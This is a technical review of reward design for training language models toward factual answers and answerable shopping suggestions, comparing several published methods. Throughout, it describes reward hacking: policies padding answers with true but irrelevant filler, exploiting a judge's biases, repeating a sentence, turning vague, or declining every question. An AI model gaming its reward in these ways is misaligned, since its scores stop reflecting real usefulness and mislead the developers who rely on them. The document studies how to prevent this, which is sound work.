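| Quantity | Short answer, 4 of 5 claims supported | Long answer, 40 of 50 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision, $F/T$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First term, $F/(T+1)$ | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Detail term with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Detail term with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Chen and colleagues add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. But the 1 also gives the long answer a lead of 0.12, so the first term alone mildly favours more claims. This advantage shrinks as answers get longer, and going from 50 claims to 100 at the same precision adds less than 0.01.

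The first term also determines when an extra claim pays off. If the evidence supports the new claim with probability $q$, the expected value of the term rises when

$$\frac{F+q}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

An answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.8, so a fifth claim is worth adding if it is more than 80% likely to be supported. Plain precision would already give the same answer a perfect score, so an uncertain claim could lower the score but not raise it. The added 1 therefore removes some of the pressure to say as little as possible. It does not keep the policy on topic, because a claim that is certain to be supported always raises the score, even if it doesn't help answer the question.

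### True but beside the point

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes. Such facts are filler claims, which are true but don't address the question.

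To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward. They used about 4,000 questions that another language model wrote, such as how credit card interest works. The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
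|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone cut the number of unsupported claims by more than half, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised precision further, to 74.5, and reduced the win rate to 36.9%. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen this model, even though it made about as many unsupported claims per answer as the model trained on precision alone (10.5 compared with 10.1). Precision rose because the answers contained about eight more true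 claims, and Chen and colleagues found that many of the added claims were general statements with little relevance to the question.

The effect is surprisingly large for a weight of 0.01. Doubling supported claims from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.007 to the reward, so some of the difference between those two models may be due to chance variation between training runs. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The pattern is much clearer at a weight of 0.1. There, the detail term produced the most supported claims in the table and brought the win rate back below 50% despite the relevance term.

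Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the headline result doesn't use the detail term. The main model's precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims.

Even with this term, filler can raise the reward. Winning the comparison adds 0.1, and an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 can gain slightly more than that from the first term by adding 12 claims that are certain to pass. If an answer would lose the comparison anyway, further padding carries no penalty. A single verdict on the whole answer would remove this incentive, because extra true claims could not make up for a false one.

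Suggestions have their own kind of filler, the catch-all question about a shop's most popular products, so a factuality reward for them also needs a separate relevance term.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Its precision, 67.8, was almost the same as that of their main model, trained with GRPO, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They attribute GRPO's lead both to the reward and to learning from answers the model writes during training. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision and matched for length, but not checked for relevance, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. About 11 points of the 16.6-point gap between DPO and the main model come from the relevance term.

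### Two minutes or five seconds

The original VeriScore software took about two minutes to check one answer, mainly because it processed the sentences one by one. Chen and colleagues processed all the sentences at once, then all the claims, and ran the web searches in parallel. This cut the average time per answer to less than five seconds.

Checking at this speed also requires a lot of hardware. The checker ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, while training and text generation together used 40. With four answers for each of 4,000 questions, one pass through the data produces 16,000 answers to check. At 40 claims per answer, that means about 640,000 web searches. Suggestions would take far less work to check, since a list of three may presuppose only a few facts and a catalogue lookup takes less work than a web search.

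Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that no human checked the results, because they considered $4 per answer too expensive. They also warn that a policy trained against VeriScore may adapt to VeriScore's quirks. To reduce this risk, they used different language models for training and evaluation. Llama-3.3-70B checked claims during training, and the original VeriScore models checked them in the final test. The original 8-billion-parameter model judged relevance in training, and GPT-4o judged it in the test. But both claim checkers follow the same procedure, so a policy that learned to write easily searchable claims would do well with either.

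### A checklist instead of a search

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved the searching to before training. Their method, KLCF, developed at Baidu, aims to make a model state more of what it already knows and invent less.

For each training question, the original model writes eight answers. Software extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small truthfulness model, which learns to estimate from a claim's wording whether it is true.

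During reinforcement learning, a checker compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer states $c$ of the listed facts correctly, contradicts $x$ and omits $m$, the main part of the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{c}{c+x+m} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{c}{c+x} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar s$$

where $\bar s$ is the truthfulness model's average score for all claims in the answer. For a checklist of ten facts, an answer that gets six right, contradicts two and omits two earns 0.6 for coverage and 0.75 for accuracy. If $\bar s$ is 0.8, the total is 0.74. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct format and penalise excessive length.

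The table shows what each part contributes in experiments with Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are measured on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, with recall calculated against a target of 32 supported claims. The win rate is against the original model on LongFact, another set of questions that call for detailed answers.

| Factual reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
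|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8% |

Using the truthfulness score alone raised precision by almost 29 points but nearly halved recall. The checklist prevented the drop in recall because omitting a listed fact lowers the reward. It also discourages filler more than a count of true claims would, since only listed facts earn credit for coverage. But a checklist drawn from the model's own answers could still include facts of little relevance if those answers went off topic.

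The very high win rates are against a pretrained model that had not learned to follow instructions and had to imitate ten examples, so almost any training on answering questions should help. When Li and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version, precision on LongFact rose only from 78.8 to 80.8, while recall against a target of 64 claims rose from 41.2 to 68.6. For an instruction-tuned model, KLCF seems mainly to increase the number of facts produced, at about the same accuracy.

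One of Li and colleagues' comparisons appears to contradict the Meta results. Starting from a reasoning model, they used FActScore alone as the factual reward and got a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact. When they also rewarded the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%. In the Meta experiments, adding a detail term had lowered the win rate. The different judging criteria may explain this. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so extra facts could improve an answer's rank even if the question didn't call for them. In the Meta experiments, GPT-4o judged how well the answer followed the user's instructions. A win rate can therefore reveal filler only if the judging criteria penalise it.

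KLCF computes its reward in 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for a parallel version of VeriScore, and needs no searches during training. Preparation takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results in later training runs. The disadvantage is that the checklist and the truthfulness model remain fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't teach a model new facts and may reinforce errors it already has.

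These are serious drawbacks for a shop, where prices change daily and most of the products were not in the original model's training data. But a shop could build the checklist from its catalogue instead of the model's memory, and rebuild it each night for the products shoppers ask about most.

### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The Meta reward and ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics check only the final answer. A model can therefore make a false statement in its reasoning, still reach the correct answer, and earn the full reward, and that reward makes the false statement more likely.

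*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), also published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, introduces FSPO, a method that checks each sentence of a model's reasoning. It needs questions that come with evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. A verifier gives a sentence 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if neither applies, as with "Wait". FSPO adds the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

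FSPO then adjusts GRPO's advantages, which normally apply to the whole output. If an output has a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, the tokens of that sentence get the negative of the advantage. If an output has a negative advantage but the evidence supports one of its sentences, the tokens of that sentence get a positive advantage. Training can thus discourage false steps in outputs that reach a correct answer and preserve true steps in outputs that reach a wrong one.

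Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematical problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, where the model must pick the correct answer from two options, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Plain GRPO on the same training data did worse. This method can also reward true but useless sentences, but its outputs were about as long as those from plain GRPO, so the policy apparently did not pad its reasoning much.

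A sentence can still mix true and false facts, and the verifier can be wrong. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) addresses both problems. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into single facts and marks the tokens that express each one. A verifier scores how well the evidence supports each fact, and the method rescales this score to a number $s$ between −1 and 1.

To estimate how far to trust that score, FARCA removes the sentence of evidence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verifier probably wasn't relying on the evidence. The size of the change, $\Delta$, determines a weight $w$, which then blends the output's ordinary advantage $A$ with one based on the fact:

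$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\Delta-0.16}{0.2}\right), \qquad \hat A = (1-w)\,A + w\,s\,|A|$$

Suppose an output has an advantage of 1 and contains a fact with a score of −0.8. If removing the evidence changes the score by 0.9, $w$ is 0.98 and the fact's tokens get an advantage of −0.76. If the score changes by only 0.05, the verdict is doubtful, so $w$ is 0.37 and the tokens' advantage falls to 0.34 but stays positive.

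This works for false facts only if the verifier gives a middling score to facts that the evidence doesn't mention. If it gives contradicted and unmentioned facts the same low score, removing the contradicting sentence doesn't change the fact's score. With $s = -1$ and $\Delta = 0$, the false fact would keep an advantage of 0.38, and training would continue to reinforce it. In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues found that three verifiers were more accurate when $\Delta$ was larger, but that result doesn't separate false facts from true ones.

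The main experiments compared several methods on four tests of hallucination. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| GRPO on mathematics only | 9.7 |
| GRPO on mathematics and factual questions | 23.2 |
| FSPO | 20.0 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model much less truthful. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from adding factual questions and rewarding only the correct answer. FARCA's checking of individual facts added another 2.1 points. Removing either the assignment to tokens or the reliability weight lowered the score by about one point. Without margins of error, this is little evidence that either component helps.

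FSPO did worse than plain GRPO on all four tests with this model and on three of four with a Llama model, contrary to Li and Ng's findings. The newer study used smaller models, and its version of FSPO may not have been tuned as well as the original. Still, the results are evidence that sentence-level checks don't reliably improve on a simple reward for correct answers.

The model trained with FARCA solved 63.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematical questions, compared with 54.8% after GRPO on mathematics alone. FARCA's factual reward doesn't obviously explain this 8-point gain, because FARCA trains on mathematical problems with ordinary GRPO and applies the factual reward only to other questions. Some other difference between the training runs may have contributed to the scores.

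The tokens that contain a false claim are much easier to find in a list of suggestions than in a chain of reasoning. Each suggestion is on its own line, so if the second one has a false premise, the developer can lower the advantage of that line alone, without needing GPT-4o to find the tokens.

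## Combining several checks into one reward

An answerability test, a factuality check and a usefulness judge can each score the same suggestion, but GRPO compares outputs using a single number for each. The reward designer must therefore decide how much to penalize a suggestion that fails one check but does well on the others.

Suppose a shopper writes "I need a hair dryer for my trip to Osaka", and the model offers the four suggestions in the table. Each has scores between 0 and 1 for answerability, factuality and information gain, in that order. The sum rule multiplies each score by one third and adds the results, while the product rule multiplies the three scores together. The all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 if every score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The gate rule gives an unanswerable suggestion a reward of 0, and an answerable one the average of its factuality and information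 gain scores.

| Suggestion | Scores | Sum | Product | All-or-nothing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which folding dryers weigh under 500 grams?" | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Which hair dryers have good reviews?" | 1, 1, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "Does my hotel already have a hair dryer?" | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Which of your solar-powered dryers is smallest?" (the shop has none) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

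The hotel question is fluent and informative, and many travellers would like to know the answer, but a shop can't answer it without seeing the hotel room. Adding the scores still gives it two thirds of the maximum reward, so GRPO will make it more likely if the other outputs in the group do worse. Multiplying them gives it zero, and since no reward can then be negative, an output with zero reward never has a positive advantage. QualEQS multiplies its three scores, so it has this protection for each suggestion.

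The gate stops the hotel question too, but the solar question keeps half the reward because the gate doesn't include factuality. If it did, only information gain would be left to count, and the gate would give the same rewards as the product. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that, in general, multiplying by a pass-or-fail score is equivalent to gating on it. The two rules differ when the score is graded. If the judge gives answerability a 0.6, a product cuts the reward by 40%, while a gate either blocks the suggestion or lets it through at full value, depending on the threshold.

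The list as a whole also needs a reward. Averaging the suggestions' scores is lenient in much the same way as summing the checks. If the product rule scores each suggestion, a list of two flawless suggestions and the hotel question averages 2/3, so the policy can still earn a fairly high reward when one in every three suggestions is bad. Multiplying the scores across the list would reduce that reward to zero.

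### Changing the weights or adding a gate

Giving the important check more weight can make a summed reward rank suggestions correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the important skill, because another skill may be much easier to learn. If answerability has more weight than all the other scores together, no unanswerable suggestion can outscore an answerable one. The suggestion reward that gives 0.6 to an all-pass checklist and 0.4 to predicted clicks works this way.

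In the NVIDIA study *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. When they lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers on the AIME test hardly changed. The model clearly began to write longer answers only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

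They then added a gate so that the length reward counted only if the answer was correct. The gate loosened the length limit but did little to improve accuracy overall. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four test sets and stayed the same on the fourth.

The gate was more effective when combined with GDPO, which changes how GRPO compares outputs. Suppose a group has two outputs and the reward is the sum of two pass-or-fail checks. GRPO gives the outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better output passed twice as many checks in the second case. GDPO normalises each reward separately across the group and then adds the results, so the advantages in the second case are twice as large as in the first. With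 GDPO and the gate together, accuracy on AIME was 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were overlong. This was the only version that beat the untrained model's accuracy of 55.4%.

GDPO can't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues expect nonzero advantages in an example where each of three outputs passes exactly one of two checks. But when the two checks have equal weight, their normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is zero.

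A shop could combine the two ideas by rewarding answerability and adding a second reward for information gain only when the suggestion is answerable. Adding a colour or a price limit to a question is probably easier for a policy than learning what the catalogue contains, so rewarding information gain without that condition would have the same problem as the length reward.

AliExpress already has a gate in a related system. *SAM-D2Q* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write search queries for product listings. Shoppers never see these queries, but the search engine adds their words to the listing so that more searches find it. The reward is a weighted sum of relevance to the product, visual detail and commercial value, which depends on how often people search for the new words and then buy. Adding "casual dress" to a man's shirt could score well on commercial value,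 so the gate sets the whole reward to zero if the query has little relevance to the product or adds no useful new words. In a live test, the value of goods sold rose by 3.38%, but that figure is for the full system, which also had new training data and could read product images.

A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes replacing a sum with

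$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)\cdot b$$

where $F_1$ measures overlap with the correct answer and $b$ combines a bonus for grounding the answer in sources with penalties for cost and repetition. The factor in front of $b$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an $F_1$ of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer can therefore no longer earn points for good behaviour. It also escapes the penalties, so nothing in this reward makes a short wrong answer better than a long and repetitive one.

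### How strictness makes success rare

A policy can learn from a strict rule only if some of its outputs pass and others fail. If each claim in an answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with $n$ claims is fully right with probability $0.95^n$. The last column shows how often all eight answers in a group would get the same all-or-nothing reward.

| Claims in the answer | Fully right | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
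|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 29% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

At 50 claims, roughly half of all groups contain no successes. At three claims, nearly a third have the opposite problem and contain only successes. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that knows a subject well gets most of its claims right, so long answers are fully right somewhat more often than the table suggests.

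When few answers pass, the checker's mistakes also do more harm. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, even if the checker passed it by mistake. If the checker approves every flawless answer and 5% of the flawed ones, about 8% of the rewards go to flawed answers when each answer has 20 claims. With 50 claims per answer, that share rises to 38% because so few answers are flawless.

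A strict rule, which gives no reward to a list with even one bad suggestion, suits this task because the lists are so short. If each suggestion is sound 90% of the time, 73% of lists of three are flawless, and only about 8% of groups of eight lists have equal rewards. The strict rule is practical once the policy is this good, but early in training, when perhaps half the suggestions are sound, only one list in eight would pass. Averaging the suggestions' scores at first and switching to the strict rule later would avoid that slow start.

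### Binary RAR

The best-known all-or-nothing reward for factuality is Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* by Chen and colleagues. They developed it for ordinary answers, not suggestions. The training questions came from real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4.1 selected those that call for checkable facts. For each question, Chen and colleagues saved up to ten web pages from a Google search, and dropped it if they found fewer than three reliable pages.

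During training, the policy generates eight answers to each question. A word-matching search picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the saved pages. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, then receives the question, the answer and the passages, and checks for contradictions such as a wrong date or name. The reward is 0 if the judge finds a clear contradiction and 1 otherwise. An answer doesn't lose reward for leaving something out or for adding information that the passages don't mention.

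Chen and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives, including a continuous one based on VeriScore. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over two test sets. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly. AlpacaEval tests general quality by having GPT-4.1 compare the model's answers with those of a reference model.

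| Training | Long answers, hallucination rate | Short answers, hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward from a general judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced the hallucination rate by a relative 39% for long answers and 54% for short ones. Much of the reduction for short answers comes from the model saying "I don't know", which also earns the reward. For long answers, its lead over VeriScore is only 3.1 points, and the two rewards are practically tied on one of the two test sets (29.2 and 29.5).

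The two rewards differ much more in their effect on general quality. The AlpacaEval score fell by about 1.5% with Binary RAR and by about 23% with VeriScore, even though Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore training at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit the damage. The model trained on VeriScore tended to write true statements that were off topic or too general to be informative, much like the filler claims in the Meta experiments. The difference was less pronounced with the smaller Qwen3-4B, where VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 38.4 and Binary RAR raised it to 43.0.

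Binary RAR shortened answers mostly by removing errors. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### Why pass-or-fail rewards can preserve quality

The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

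With a reward of 0 or 1, every passing answer is weighted by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the original model wrote one error-free answer three times as often as another, the ideal policy keeps that ratio. A continuous reward changes those proportions. At $\beta = 0.003$, an answer that scores 0.8 gains a factor of $e^{33}$, or more than 100 trillion, over one that scores 0.7, even if the two differ only in style. Chen and colleagues add a theoretical analysis in the newer version of the paper and say that Binary RAR makes flawed answers less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones.

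*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this ideal the filtered model, because it is the original model with all failing outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. It is the closest to the original in KL divergence of all policies that never fail. Without the KL penalty, the reward doesn't favor the filtered model over a policy that answers a question with the same safe sentence every time.

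Even perfect filtering favours short answers. Suppose the original model writes five claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, and each claim is right 95% of the time. The short answers pass 77% of the time and the long ones 36%, so after filtering, 68% of the answers are short.

In practice the effect can be much stronger. With $\beta = 0.001$, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The experiment shows that models can exploit the reward this way if the KL penalty is too weak, although the newer version's summary for general readers says that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". QualEQS also used $\beta = 0.001$, but its fixed number of suggestions and its information-gain rule make this shortcut harder.

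Chen and colleagues also tested which features of the reward matter. When the same single judge gave a rating from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit the judge's stylistic biases. Rewarding the share of claims that were not contradicted led to true but less relevant statements. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 also lowered quality, but an answer can pass that test with nearly half its claims unsupported. The experiments therefore don't include a reward that requires support for every claim.

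### Contradicted or merely unconfirmed

A reward that requires search results to support every claim would rarely be given. In the human check of VeriScore, search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided. If these rates applied independently to each claim, an answer with 20 claims would have all of them supported about once in 150,000 attempts, though it would have no contradicted claims 57% of the time. Even if all 20 claims were true and search could confirm 90% of true claims, the answer would pass only 12% of the time.

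Penalizing only contradicted claims avoids punishing true claims for which the search found no evidence. But an invented claim also passes if no retrieved passage mentions its subject. A policy could in principle learn to replace detectable errors with inventions that the judge has no evidence against. This doesn't seem to have happened much in the biographies. The evaluation there required evidence for each claim, and the number of unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5 per answer.

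For suggestions, whether a premise needs support or only a lack of contradiction should depend on what it is about. A shop's catalogue is a complete record of what the shop sells. If it lists no solar-powered dryer, the premise that the shop has one is false, although no entry contradicts it. A check that only looked for contradictions would probably pass a question about such a dryer, so premises about products, prices and stock should need support. Product pages are much less complete about other facts. "Will this dryer work on Japanese voltage?" presupposes that Japan's mains supply may differ from the shopper's, and it would make little sense to reject the question because the page doesn't mention Japan. Background premises like this one should pass if nothing contradicts them.

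Like VeriScore, Binary RAR's judge examines claims, so a shop would have to rewrite its prompt to cover presuppositions.

### FORK: between a sum and a product

Instead of using a strict pass-or-fail rule, a reward can combine graded scores so that a high one can't fully make up for a low one. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a reward called FORK. FORK addresses a weakness of checklist rewards, which give credit for each listed point that an answer covers. Because these rewards don't penalize extra material, the policy can cover more of the list by writing a great deal.

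FORK uses coverage of the checklist as recall and adds a measure of precision. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence. Each item on the checklist has one point of credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences about the same item get a third of a point each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the grader. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. With recall $R$, the reward is

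$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $\beta$ is the importance of recall relative to precision, not the KL coefficient. At $\beta = 1$, the reward is the harmonic mean of the two. For an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, the average is 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the product is 0.09.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions. GPT-5.4 judged the results, and the win rate compares the trained model's answers with the original model's.

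| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – |
| Checklist coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with necessity and correctness as two extra items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage alone made answers almost four times as long, and the judge nearly always rated them worse. Adding necessity and correctness to the checklist barely helped. Coverage is a weighted sum, so a policy can fail those two items and make up for it with the others. FORK used the same two criteria, but its formula didn't let other items make up for failing them.

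Another experiment kept FORK's measurements but replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average. Recall fell from 32.5 to 26.2, and precision rose only from 53.2 to 55.3. With an average, a one-point gain in precision raises the reward as much as a one-point gain in recall, so the policy can concentrate on whichever is easier to improve. The harmonic mean gives more reward for improving the lower score. A small gain in recall raises it $(P/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in precision, which is 2.8 times as much at a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.3.

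The judge's overall preference did nearly as well as FORK on win rate and requires only one comparison per answer. But its recall was lower, and win rates in this study depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, had a win rate of 20.7% with the main instructions and 88.6% with another set. FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8% with the same change. FORK's grader uses its own knowledge, not retrieved evidence, to judge whether a sentence is correct, so a stricter formula does not help with errors that the grader shares with the policy.

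For a list of suggestions, the checklist could contain the things a shopper may want next. Two questions about a dryer's weight would then earn credit for only one item, so replacing one of them with a question about voltage would raise the reward.

### High scores for useless text

Multiplying scores into one reward can work less well than keeping them separate. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters to write a short explanation before answering a question. They scored the explanations on plausibility, lack of repetition and consistency with the correct answer. One version multiplied the scores into a single reward. Other versions labelled each training text with a separate marker for each score, so that developers could later request text with top scores on all three. On all five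 test sets, the best version with separate markers scored 1.6 to 3.5 points higher than the multiplied version on a combined measure. On two of them, the multiplied version did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone.

The range of the scores may be part of the reason. Consistency runs from −1 to 1, so the product can be negative. If consistency is −0.2, raising plausibility from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.06 to −0.18, and the more plausible explanation gets a lower reward. Rescaling the scores to start at zero before multiplying them prevents this.

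Ramnath and colleagues also tried a factuality reward on questions that require general knowledge. They had a good fact checker, but it was too slow for training because each score required a call to a web service. Instead, they asked a larger language model whether the explanation was factually correct and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. The trained model could easily stay factual by repeating a true statement. For the question "Can a snow leopard swim?", it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

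They then added a reward for diversity, which multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. The snow leopard text scores 0.22, and the same sentence written once scores 1. The policy stopped repeating itself but began writing incomplete explanations. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it defined hypothermia as a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat, and never mentioned Venus.

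Ramnath and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happened, and a current model would start from much better explanations. But none of the four rules would have caught the Venus text, because it is true and doesn't repeat itself, so it can score well on both checks. The reward had no check for whether the explanation helped to answer the question.

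## Rewarding a model for declining

Testing suggestions on the assistant works only if the assistant declines when it has no answer. If it is asked "Does my hotel already have a hair dryer?" and makes up an answer, the suggestion looks answerable and earns a reward.

Suppose the assistant declines a share $d$ of the suggestions it can't answer and wrongly declines a share $f$ of those it can. An answerable suggestion passes with probability $1-f$ and an unanswerable one with probability $1-d$, so the answerable one earns $d-f$ more on average. If the assistant never declines, the difference is zero and the reward provides no training signal about answerability. This argument is based on how the reward works rather than on experiments, and the studies below trained models to answer questions, not to suggest them.

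Many assistants probably have a low $d$. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training made models 24% worse at declining, averaged over two pairs of models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a further difficulty for agents, whose reason to decline may appear only after a tool call.

### When declining pays

Let the reward be $r_c$ for a correct answer, $r_w$ for a wrong one and $r_a$ for declining, also called abstention. A model whose answer is correct with probability $p$ expects $p\,r_c+(1-p)\,r_w$ from answering. This exceeds $r_a$ when

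$$p > \frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}$$

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) is an early example of training with three separate rewards. Its agent finds answers by following links in a database of facts. Two later methods for language models are *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). The table also includes the reward that Wang and colleagues used for short answers.

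| Reward scheme | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being correct exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Database agent (2019) | 10 | 0 | −0.1 | 1% |
| Short answers (Wang) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, answer term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Any text without errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

For KnowRL, the calculation is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. In the last row, declining receives the same reward as a correct answer and carries no risk, so answering never gives a higher expected reward. Godin and colleagues observed this in 2019, when an agent given equal rewards for a correct answer and no answer learned to decline every time.

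With their three values, the agent declined 42% of the questions in a public dataset. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 24.8% to 40.1%, while its accuracy on all questions fell only from 24.8% to 23.5%.

But the agent declined far more often than the rule suggests. When Godin and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer to 1.25, the threshold was still only 7%, yet the agent answered a fifth of the questions, and about half of those answers were correct. A likely reason is that the agent tried links at random during training but followed the most probable path in the test. The relevant $p$ is the success rate during training, which can be much lower than the success rate in the test.

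### TruthRL: what the lost answers buy

Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it received search results.

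| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
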